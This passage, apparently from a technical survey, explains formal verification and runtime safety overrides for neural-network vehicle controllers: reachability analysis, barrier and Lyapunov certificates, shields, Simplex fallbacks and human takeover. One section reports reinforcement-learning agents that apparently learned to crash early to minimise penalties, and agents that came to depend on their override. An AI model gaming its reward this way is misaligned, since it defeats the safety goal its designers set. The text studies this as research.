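The proofs about ACAS Xu have the same limit. They establish what the networks advise, but Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. For the car, a stricter rule could require braking as soon as there is only enough distance left to stop. That rule depends on the car's speed and braking power, and proving that it prevents a crash requires a model of how the car moves.

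## Verifying the neural network together with the vehicle it controls

Closed-loop verification adds the vehicle's equations of motion to the analysis of its neural network. Some tools follow every possible run of the vehicle for a fixed time. Others don't follow runs and instead look for a certificate, a function whose properties prove that the vehicle is safe.

### Following a set of states

Closed-loop reachability starts from a set of states and repeats three steps:

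1. Bound the network's outputs for every state in the set.
2. Use the vehicle's equations to find a set that contains every state the vehicle could be in at the next control step.
3. Check whether the new set contains an unsafe state. If not, continue from the new set.

Suppose a car is 50 to 52 metres from an obstacle and travels at 19 to 20 metres per second. A verifier has shown that the network brakes at 4 to 5 metres per second squared in all these states. If the distance calculation treats speed as constant during a 0.1-second step, the car covers 1.9 to 2.0 metres and slows by 0.4 to 0.5 metres per second. The new set of states has distances of 48.0 to 50.1 metres and speeds of 18.5 to 19.6 metres per second.

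Both ranges have grown slightly. The calculation pairs the fastest car with the weakest braking, even if the network actually brakes harder at higher speeds. The set is therefore an over-approximation, because it includes combinations that can't occur. If the set never reaches the obstacle before the car stops, the proof covers every starting state. If it does reach the obstacle, the calculation doesn't settle whether the car could hit it.

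### How errors build up

Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, in metres, with

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + e

The car starts at x = 0, and each step adds an error e of at most 0.1 in either direction, for example from a gust of wind. After n steps, x can be as large as 0.1 × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹). With a = 0.9, this limit is 0.65 after ten steps and never exceeds 1. With a = 1.1, it is 1.59 after ten steps and 116 after fifty.

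A crude calculation can make the first case look like the second. Suppose the steering command is u = −0.1x, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u + e and the true factor is 0.9. If a tool stores only separate ranges, −r to r for x and −0.1r to 0.1r for u, it has to allow for a sum as large as 1.1r, as if the car might steer away from the centre. After ten steps it reports a bound of 1.59 metres, although the car can be at most 0.65 metres off by then. Better tools keep u as a formula in x for as long as they can, so that the two partly cancel.

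Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network and a simple environment will eventually reach a given condition. Their proof encodes a computer's memory in two real numbers, so such an algorithm could also decide whether any program ever halts, which is impossible. The problem becomes decidable if the number of steps is limited.

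### What current tools can prove

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four closed-loop tools on 12 problems. These are some of the results for three of them:

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead slows (5 s) | proof, 3.2 s | proof, 2.9 s | proof, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height (5 s) | proof, 33 s | proof, 3,466 s | no proof |
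| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training (6 s) | proof, 412 s | proof, 135 s | no proof |
| Same robot task, robust training (6 s) | proof, 2.3 s | proof, 22 s | proof, 7.6 s |
| Aeroplane stays within limits (2 s) | counterexample, 6.8 s | counterexample, 6.1 s | counterexample, 1.9 s |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking (40 s) | no proof | no result | no proof |

Although none of the networks has more than about a thousand neurons, CROWN-Reach had to split the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. The robot results suggest that designers can make verification easier by training the network on whole sets of states instead of single points. After this robust training, CORA needed about 1/180 as much time.

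Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its nonlinear speed limit, which rises with distance. The starting states probably make the problem harder. At the nearest starting point the limit is 0.403 metres per second, and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396, so an over-approximation of less than a centimetre per second is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting speeds was half as wide.

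The result can also depend on how often the controller updates its command. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as acting continuously, while the other three let it update its command at fixed intervals. For a pendulum whose controller updates every 0.05 seconds, those three tools proved that the network meets the requirement, but immrax found that the same network violates it when acting continuously.

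One of the 12 problems includes a pilot. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, uses neural networks to advise the pilot every second on whether to climb or descend. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards another one about 130 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart in height for ten seconds. For most kinds of advice the pilot can choose among three accelerations, and the requirement covers every choice. Over ten seconds this allows up to 59,049 sequences. The tools checked only a pilot who always takes the middle option or one who always takes the option that brings the aircraft closer:

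| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle option | Closest option |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proof | proof |
| 22.5 | proof | counterexample |
| 25.5 | counterexample | counterexample |
| 28.5 | counterexample | counterexample |

The result depends on the pilot at 22.5 feet per second, but no advice could guarantee the separation at 25.5. At the higher speed, aircraft that start 129 feet apart are 99.5 feet apart after two seconds, even if the pilot immediately pulls up at the model's maximum, a third of g.

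Even the two proofs at 19.5 do not cover every pilot, because making the worst choice at each step does not necessarily produce the worst sequence. An option that brings the aircraft closer now may trigger stronger advice a second later, while a milder option may not.

### Barrier functions

A reachability proof usually covers a fixed time. A barrier function can prove safety for all time by giving every state x a number B(x), which is negative in the unsafe states. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, state three conditions:

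- B(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state;
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state;
- wherever B(x) ≥ 0, the rate of change of B is at least −α(B(x)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The last condition allows B to fall while it is positive but not once it reaches 0. A vehicle that starts with B ≥ 0 therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

For a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared, a suitable function is

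B = d − v²/10

where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed. B is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, it is 10 metres. Under full braking, d and v²/10 both fall at the rate v, so B stays constant. The essential thing to prove about the network is that it brakes fully whenever B is 0. If it brakes at only 4 metres per second squared there, B falls at the rate 0.2v and the car may hit the obstacle. (A controller that acts only every 0.1 seconds needs a small extra margin.)

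A barrier function makes it possible to prove that the vehicle stays safe indefinitely by checking single control decisions, and one-step bounds on the network can help with those checks.

If chance affects the vehicle, the barrier certificate B must meet different conditions. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use three: B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The probability that the vehicle ever becomes unsafe is then at most the starting value of B.

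The calculation is short for the air taxi that diverts when its state is *degraded*. Let B be 0.05 in *normal*, 0.10 in *degraded*, 1 in *failed* and 0 in *landed*. From *normal*, the average next value of B is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.05, which is no higher than its current value. From *degraded*, it is 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.065, which is below 0.10. So the risk of failure from *normal* is at most 5 per cent. The proof establishes this bound without calculating the exact risk, which is 2.9 per cent.

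### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V shows that a system converges to a target. V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step until the system reaches the target. For the car with x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) and no errors, V = x² works because each step reduces V from x² to 0.81x².

An error of up to 0.1 weakens the result, because the next deviation can then be as large as 0.9|x| + 0.1, which is less than |x| only if |x| is more than 1. V can then be used to prove only that the car returns to within about a metre of the centre. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) requires V to fall under every allowed disturbance, which makes both training and verification considerably harder.

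For many vehicles, the conditions hold only near the target. If they hold wherever V is at most a number c, those states form a region of attraction, which means that a vehicle starting there stays there and converges to the target. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that some learned functions cannot certify convergence close to the target. In the lane example, V falls by only 0.00000019 per step at x = 0.001, so even a small numerical tolerance could hide a failure.

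### Training a certificate

For most vehicles, a certificate is harder to write by hand than it was for the braking car, so researchers train a neural network to serve as B or V, often together with the controller. Training penalizes the network at every sampled state where a condition fails. A verifier then searches for other states where a condition fails, and these become new training samples. The cycle repeats until the verifier finds none or time runs out.

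The verifier is still needed after training, because training checks a learned barrier only at sampled states. The barrier can be correct at a million samples and still fail at a state between two of them, and a vehicle that reaches that state can leave the safe region.

ReLU networks add a complication because their output consists of flat pieces joined at creases, where the rate of change isn't well defined. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) showed that it is enough to check, on each flat piece along the boundary B = 0, that the vehicle's motion never points towards lower values of B. The condition is exact, so a failure proves that the certificate is invalid. Earlier methods could reject valid certificates and could not prove a certificate invalid.

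Other researchers have made the check smaller or faster. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses a network that is positive away from the target by construction, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) extends the verifier α,β-CROWN to Lyapunov functions and reports that it runs 40 to 10,000 times as fast as the SMT solver dReal. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) outperforms SMT-based methods on barrier functions and handles much larger networks.

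### Checking a certificate during operation

Henzinger and colleagues studied a satellite that approaches another one. Its state has six dimensions, three for relative position and three for relative velocity. They first used an existing tool to check four learned barrier functions over the whole state space:

| Barrier network | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | valid | 50 s |
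| 4 layers of 8 neurons | valid | 253 s |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | no verdict | over 2 hours |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | invalid | 6 s |

A satellite visits only a tiny part of that space, so the researchers also built a monitor that checks the barrier function for states the satellite could soon reach. Every 0.1 seconds, the monitor calculates a set containing all the states the satellite could reach within a chosen time. This calculation needs the equations of motion and the limits on thrust, but not the controller. If the set includes an unsafe state, the monitor checks the part of the boundary B = 0 that lies within the set. If a condition fails there, the monitor raises a warning and can trigger a fail-safe response.

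The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second look-ahead. For the network that verification had left undecided, it flagged violations in 5 of 323 test runs with a 4-second look-ahead and in 164 with a 20-second one. A longer look-ahead leaves more time to react, but it also produces warnings about places the satellite might never reach. If the satellite is already near the boundary, the warning can still come too late.

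This monitor relies on the equations being right. Cao and colleagues instead test whether the observed motion still fits a learned barrier function B. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the latest change in B and λ sets the sensitivity. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α. If B does not rise on average, at most a fraction α of runs will ever trigger an alarm.

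With α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 20. Suppose B rises by 0.02 at every step and λ stays at 5, although the actual method adjusts λ. The score then grows by 10 per cent per step and reaches 20 after 32 steps, by which time B has risen by 0.64, most of the way to the unsafe value of 1. Cao and colleagues therefore describe an alarm as evidence against the certificate, not as a prediction of danger. Ordinary fluctuations have little effect on the score, because a rise of 0.02 followed by an equal fall multiplies it by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. On a robot policy that acts on images and instructions, evaluating B and updating the monitors took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

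### Controllers that use cameras

All these methods require a model of what the controller observes in each state. No formula gives this for a camera, so researchers often use a learned image generator, as in the test of the taxiing controller. The generator takes the vehicle's state and a few numbers that vary the scene.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) applied this to a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from 32 × 32 pixel images, and another chooses the braking command 20 times per second. The researchers divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to prove for each cell that the car stops in time, whatever images the generator produces.

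| Images and method | Safe cells | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, earlier method by Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

On the grey images, following the states forwards proved 2,208 of the safe cells. Working backwards proved 3,774, including all 2,669 that the earlier method had proved. When working backwards, the tool calculates which states could still lead to a crash in the remaining time, then shows that the car can't be in any of them, so it doesn't have to follow an ever larger set of states to the end of the run. On the colour images, the method had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells, and the whole task would take an estimated 3,600 GPU-hours.

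One crash is enough to mark a whole cell, so a marked cell may also contain safe starting states. Some crashes may also happen whatever the network does, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 25 metres to stop at the model's maximum braking.

The colour generator's extra inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting, so the proof covers a stated range of conditions. Because these inputs can change at every step, the proof must cover even light that flickers 20 times per second. This makes the proof harder, but it is still valid.

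A neural network that is easier to verify can be less accurate. For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the original distance estimator with a simpler one. In tests with about 10 GPU-hours each, the tool verified 120 cells with the simpler estimator and 10 with one of the original type and size. But the simpler estimator's average error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for the larger one.

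The guarantee applies only to images the generator produces, and no theorem relates those images to the ones an actual camera would capture. On a common measure of similarity to real frames, where 1 is a perfect match, the colour generator scored 0.82 and an older one 0.49. The frames used as real ones came from a driving simulator.

Another approach models the errors in the position estimate instead of the images. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) record how often the estimate is wrong, and by how much, in different states. They use these records to build an interval MDP, whose probabilities are ranges, and a model checker finds the lowest probability of success within those ranges. They apply the method to an artificial navigation task and to a simulated car that estimates its position from images and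 must swing back and forth to climb a hill.

The next step is to check whether the model still fits in a new environment. Recordings from that environment give a probability that the new error rates lie within the model's ranges. If that probability is 90 per cent and the model guarantees success in 95 per cent of runs, the overall chance of success is at least 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. Wider ranges make the model more likely to fit but lower the success rate it can guarantee.

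The model samples environmental conditions independently at every step, but a patch of fog can degrade many images in a row. Treating the resulting errors as independent can understate the risk, just as averaging attentive and distracted pilots did.

### Policies with memory

A policy that receives one camera image at a time may need information from earlier images. Recurrent networks keep this information in a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step and uses to compute its next action. The same image can therefore lead to different actions, depending on the images that came before it.

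Marzari and colleagues define such a policy as unsafe for an observation o if some feasible hidden state h makes the network choose an unsafe action. "Feasible" means that a real sequence of observations and actions could have produced h. A tool can easily bound each number in h, but those bounds also allow combinations of values that no history could produce.

Suppose a copilot's memory holds the number of warnings it has given and the number of answers it has received, each from 0 to 5. There can't be more answers than warnings, so 15 of the 36 combinations are impossible. A verification tool given only the two ranges may return a counterexample in which the pilot has answered three warnings after receiving one. Here an engineer can add the missing rule. In a trained network, the hidden state can contain hundreds of unlabeled numbers, so nobody knows which rules to add.

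One remedy is to copy the network for each time step and follow the memory from the start, as in earlier work that Akintunde and colleagues cite. The verification problem grows with every step, and the proof again ends at a fixed time. Another remedy is to approximate the memory with a finite list of states, but 20 hidden numbers with 10 levels each give 10²⁰ states. In shared operation, the possible histories also depend on what the person does. A pilot who never answers, or who answers before the warning ends, can put the memory into states that no scripted pilot produced in training.

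### Several controllers

When several learned controllers interact, each one's feasible histories depend on what the others do. Marzari and colleagues describe checking each controller separately, which tools can do in parallel, but it is still an open question when separate checks are enough to show that the whole team is safe.

The VerticalCAS problem assumes that the other aircraft flies straight ahead. If both aircraft carry the system, both could climb in response to each other and stay at the same height, even though each network's advice would work against an aircraft that doesn't react. The requirement that they stay 100 feet apart concerns both aircraft, so a complete check has to follow them together. But if each aircraft has 1,000 states, two have a million joint states and four have 10¹².

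Contracts that specify how each aircraft must behave can keep the verification problem smaller. If one aircraft is required to climb and the other to descend, engineers can check each network against its own requirement and then use the two requirements to prove that the aircraft stay separated. The aircraft then need a reliable way to coordinate which one climbs, and the pilots have to follow the advice.

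## Overriding unsafe actions during training and operation

When a learned controller is too complex to verify, engineers can place a simpler component between it and the vehicle. This component checks each action before the vehicle carries it out and replaces any that could violate a safety requirement. The proof then covers the component and a model of the vehicle, and the network can select any action the component allows.

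### Building a shield

A shield is a component that overrides a controller's unsafe actions, and a program computes it from a specification and a model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second can flow out at any time. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. A learned controller chooses when to open and close the valve to save energy.

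The program treats this as a game in which the tank picks the worst flows that the model allows. Goodall and colleagues give the steps:

1. Remove every state that already breaks the specification.
2. Remove every remaining state in which each available action could lead to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.
4. In each state that is left, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a removed state.

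With the tank's level measured in whole litres, level 0 violates the specification. If the valve has to stay closed for one more second, level 1 is also unsafe, because a litre may flow out in that second. Level 2 is unsafe with two seconds left, and level 3 with three. The shield therefore forbids closing the valve at 3 litres and allows it at 4. Near the top, opening the valve can let in 6 litres before it may close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. A rule that closed the valve when the tank was full would act too late.

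Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if the modelled tank could then cause a violation that no later action prevents. The shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. Checking and replacing actions also works after training. Retraining the network doesn't invalidate the shield, because the shield doesn't depend on the network.

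The shield's safety guarantee depends on the model. If a burst pipe let in 3 litres per second, a rate outside the model, opening the valve at 93 litres could flood the tank. The construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so after such an event the shield may allow any action.

In shared operation, the shield must keep the system safe against the person's actions as well. A householder who can open the valve by hand at any time can always make the tank overflow. Step 2 would then remove every state, so no shield would exist without some assumption about the householder.

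Zero risk is also impossible in many probabilistic models. In the air taxi example, even the best policy fails with probability 0.059 from *degraded*. Continuing for one step and then diverting raises this to 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.059, or about 0.24. A shield with a risk limit of 0.10 would therefore allow only the diversion. But limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole flight, because small risks add up. Goodall and colleagues describe a shield that keeps a risk budget for the whole run and deducts the extra risk of each action. When a proposed action would exceed the remaining budget, the shield substitutes the safest action.

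### Shields, barrier filters and Simplex

A barrier-function filter changes a command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe. It needs a valid barrier function B, such as the one for the braking car in the previous section. If û is the controller's command, s the current state and s′ the next one, the filter solves

minimize ‖u − û‖² subject to B(s′) ≥ (1 − λ)B(s)

and sends u to the vehicle. With λ = 0.1, the safety margin B may shrink by at most a tenth per step.

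The Simplex arrangement pairs the learned controller with a fallback controller. A monitor predicts the vehicle's next state and switches to the fallback immediately if the fallback could no longer keep the vehicle safe from that state. Engineers call such arrangements run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

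Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and updates its commands every 0.1 seconds. The learned controller wants to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The shield in this example can choose between accelerating, coasting and full braking:

| Distance | Shield | Barrier filter (λ = 0.1) | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | allows all three actions | leaves the command unchanged | leaves the controller in charge |
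| 50 m | allows all three actions | brakes at 2.5 m/s² | leaves the controller in charge |
| 42 m | forbids accelerating | brakes at 4.5 m/s² | brakes fully |

Simplex intervenes later and more abruptly than the filter, but it gives the learned controller more freedom and needs only a fallback and a test for when to use it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, distinguish two forms of this test. An explicit test checks whether the next state lies in a safe set that engineers worked out beforehand. An implicit test simulates the fallback from the next state, which takes more computing but doesn't require engineers to describe the safe set.

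Some versions don't need a fallback that has been proved safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, instead check the fallback's commands during operation. In their simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft avoided collisions even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that if such a check runs out of time, the vehicle follows the last command sequence that passed.

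### Checking that reality matches the model

All three devices can fail if the vehicle doesn't behave like its model. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, therefore add a check on the model itself. They start with a proof that a vehicle stays safe as long as its controller chooses from a set of permitted actions. For example, a car may always brake, and may accelerate if it would still have room to stop. From the proof, a tool derives two monitors:

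- The controller monitor tests whether the proof permits a proposed action in the current state.
- The model monitor tests whether the last step fitted the equations. If a car at 20 metres per second accelerated at 2 metres per second squared for 0.1 seconds, it should have moved 2.01 metres and reached 20.2 metres per second.

The agent may choose only permitted actions as long as the model monitor detects no mismatch between the model and the environment. Fulton and Platzer prove that, if the environment is modelled accurately, an agent restricted in this way never reaches an unsafe state, even during training, whichever learning algorithm it uses.

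When the model monitor fails, the agent may try any action, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the permitted ones. This is the weakest part of the design, since the agent gets the most freedom when the least is known about its surroundings. One variant reduces this risk by rewarding the agent for returning to states that the model describes well.

They tested the method on a simulated car that follows another. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting situations:

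| Training | Crashes | Loses the car ahead | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With both monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |

The monitors prevented every crash, but the car followed properly from fewer than 4 per cent of the starting situations. Fulton and Platzer write that the monitored car falls behind less often, but their table shows the opposite. They also deliberately broke the model by moving the cars closer together with a probability of 5 per cent. The monitored policy then crashed from 5 starting situations, while the ordinary policy crashed from 10,561. At a probability of 50 per cent, the monitored policy crashed from 41 starting situations, and the variant that rewards a return to the model crashed from 34.

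### Shields that learn about the vehicle

A fixed model has to assume the worst about everything that engineers don't know, which can make a shield far too cautious. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, let the shield relax as it gathers measurements. Their main example is a train that must stop before a given point. Its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown constants. If B is the strongest braking command, the train is certain to slow down at a rate of at least

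(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ).

In an example with invented numbers, B is 1 metre per second squared and the train travels at 20 metres per second. With only the bounds θ ≥ 0.6 and φ ≤ 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.5 and the shield has to reserve 400 metres for stopping. The train then accelerates at 0.50 when the command is 0.5 and at −0.40 when the command is −0.5. Dividing the difference in acceleration by the difference in command gives an estimate of 0.9 for θ. Each measurement contains noise, so the shield combines many measurements and keeps a margin. If the new bounds are θ ≥ 0.88 and φ ≤ 0.06, the shield can reduce the reserve to 244 metres.

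Engineers verify the shield once, for all values of the bounds, so they don't have to repeat the proof when the bounds change. The proof also requires that a tighter bound never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because noise can sometimes produce a false bound. This version also assumes that θ and φ are constant, so bounds learned on dry rails could be wrong if rain made the rails slippery halfway through a journey. Another version allows the slope of the track to vary but assumes a limit on how quickly it changes, so a measurement in one place also limits what the slope can be nearby.

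### A learned taxiing function

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the run-time protection Collins Aerospace built for an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line using camera images. Separate monitors estimate the same distance from GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors. A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager orders normal speed, slow speed or a halt.

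Halting is safe for the aircraft but blocks the runway. The slow setting is useful because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. The manager accounts for both the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest. Engineers generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness, and used AGREE to check the contracts between components.

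To provoke errors, the team trained a network only on morning images and used it at four in the afternoon. They also trained a network on afternoon images and used it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report how many runs there were or how many stops were needless, so the demonstration doesn't show how reliable the protection is. A single wrong estimate could also spread to all three monitors, because the image monitor can reset the GPS position and the inertial monitor starts from the better of those two estimates.

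Cofer asks whether monitors and fallbacks can really be easier to verify than the network they guard. Even a simple monitor can contain mistakes. NASA has a tool for generating monitors that is also called Copilot but is unrelated to the air taxi. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) built a verifier that compares each generated program with its specification. It found several bugs in the tool, including a function that returned 1 instead of 0 for an input of 0.

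### Violations and lost performance

In *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, Squires, Odom and Kira (2025) compared barrier overrides with five methods that had none. In the aircraft task, a small simulated plane had to follow waypoints without flying too slowly, too fast or too low. The override had no unsafe runs during training, while each of the other five methods had at least 10,000. The override's reward was close to that of the method that ignored safety.

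The aircraft's nonlinear equations make finding the smallest correction too slow. The researchers therefore searched along a line between the controller's command and a known safe one. Even an override that ignored the command and always applied the safe manoeuvre earned a competitive reward.

In the second task, merging lanes in a car, each unsafe step added a 1-point penalty, and a crash ended the run. Some methods designed to reduce the penalty appear to have learned to crash early, because one crash led to a smaller total penalty than a long drive with many small violations. The override had no unsafe runs here either, but the other cars in the simulation never changed lanes, which is also an assumption of the proof.

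Shielding had larger drawbacks in other experiments. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares shielding with a method that repairs the controller's safety certificate once for each new obstacle. In 200 runs on one test, the shield succeeded 97 per cent of the time, earned 6 per cent less reward and took 573 seconds of computing. The repair method succeeded every time and took 96 seconds. The shield had to intervene again whenever it met the same obstacle, between 241 and 1,354 times depending on the test.

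Overrides can also slow training. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), training with a predictive filter and all the proposed modifications took five times as long as ordinary training. A shield that learns its model can disrupt a policy each time it changes. In some of the tests in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward dropped after an update and recovered as the policy adapted. In most of them, there were about as many violations as with a shield that knew the true model from the start.

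### The person as a fallback

A system can also fall back on the person, but people take longer to react. A vehicle that travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and brakes at rate b needs

vt + v²/(2b)

metres to stop. For the car at 20 metres per second, braking takes 40 metres. An automatic fallback that reacts in 0.1 seconds adds 2 metres, for a total of 42. A driver who takes over after 5 seconds adds 100 metres, for a total of 140.

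If the car relies on the driver, it therefore has to recognize the danger almost 100 metres earlier. The takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds that Eriksson and Stanton measured correspond to stopping distances of 78 to 554 metres, and no fixed warning distance is long enough if the driver never responds.

A better design slows the car while asking the driver. If the car brakes at 1 metre per second squared during the 5 seconds, it covers 87.5 metres and its speed falls to 15 metres per second. The driver then needs another 22.5 metres to stop, for a total of 110 metres. If the driver still hasn't responded when only the automatic stopping distance remains, the car brakes fully by itself. Like the copilot's five-second switch, this design gives the person time to decide but doesn't rely on an answer.

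The design works for cars because a stationary car is usually safe. An air taxi can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to fly to a landing site, possibly with the same faulty sensors that caused the problem.

### False alarms and repeated switching

A monitor that checks ten times per second makes 36,000 checks per hour. If each check has a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the car brakes for no reason about once every three hours, which is dangerous in traffic and may lead the driver to switch the system off. Fulton and Platzer's monitors can also raise false alarms, because deriving them from a proof can make them stricter than the model.

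Requiring three failed checks in a row removes most random false alarms, but a vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels another 4 metres during the extra 0.2 seconds. It also doesn't help with persistent errors, such as glare on a camera. Mild first responses, like the slow setting on the taxiing aircraft, make false alarms less harmful. Adaptive shields reduce needless interventions by replacing cautious guesses with measurements.

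An override can also switch on and off rapidly. The fallback brings the vehicle just inside the safe set, the learned controller steers it back to the edge, and the fallback takes over again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) warns that such switching can make a vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that this can't happen in the traditional Simplex design, because the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. With that design, however, a single false alarm ends the use of the learned controller.

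The usual remedy for rapid switching between the network and its fallback is a dwell time, a minimum period that the fallback must stay in charge before it returns control to the network. The delay must apply only to the return, since delaying the switch to the fallback would break the safety guarantee. Phan and colleagues also retrain the network on the situation that caused the switch, so that the same situation is less likely to recur. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that such retraining prevented later violations by a controller for a small power grid.

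### Policies that lean on the override

If an override always prevents the worst outcome, a policy has little reason to learn to avoid it. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, with and without overrides, and tested each one both ways. In one set of experiments, a spacecraft had to dock with another without exceeding a speed limit. The table gives the share of successful attempts for agents trained with a Simplex override, with or without a penalty for each intervention:

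| Task | Penalty in training | Override on | Override off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

The penalty made the agents less dependent on the override, though in two dimensions they also did worse with it on. Agents with the same settings but different random starting values also differed in how much they depended on the override. Across all the experiments, the best method was to train without an override and penalize violations, which is acceptable only where violations do no harm, as in a simulator.

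An agent's dependence on its override matters if a person can switch the override off. A pilot who did so with the agent in the table's first row would be left with an agent that docks successfully a third of the time. If the override stays on, the dependence arguably doesn't matter. Alshiekh and colleagues say that a shield that corrects a policy's actions has to remain active after training, because the policy may still choose unsafe actions. Training with the filter can even help, since in *FAITH* (2026) performance fell when the policy had not learned to work with its filter.

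Operators can at least monitor how often the override acts. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports one experiment in which it acted on 80.6 per cent of steps, so the fallback was in control most of the time.

### When the override and the person disagree

Engineers have to decide whose commands the override may change. If it checks only the software's commands, it can't prevent a crash like the one in Texas, where the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor. If it checks the final command to the vehicle, it also overrules the person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* allows for this, since the main controller in its scheme can be a human pilot.

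Overruling people is easiest to justify when they have no time to correct a mistake, as when a pilot is about to hit the ground. But a person may know something that the model leaves out. For example, a driver trapped on a railway crossing may have to drive through the lowered barrier, which a shield against collisions would block.

A filter that makes small corrections can avoid some of these conflicts. *Safety with Agency* (2025) tested one with people in a racing simulator. It improved safety and satisfaction over unaided driving without reducing drivers' sense of control. It also gave them more control and comfort than a conventional safety filter while remaining robust. However, the filter learned its safety limits from the simulator instead of deriving them from equations, so these measured results don't prove that it is safe. Commuters may also accept different corrections than racing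 drivers do.

Small corrections don't help the driver on the crossing, who needs the override to give way completely. Designers can provide a deliberate action for this, such as holding down a button, that an accidental press on the accelerator can't trigger. The specification then has to include the exception:

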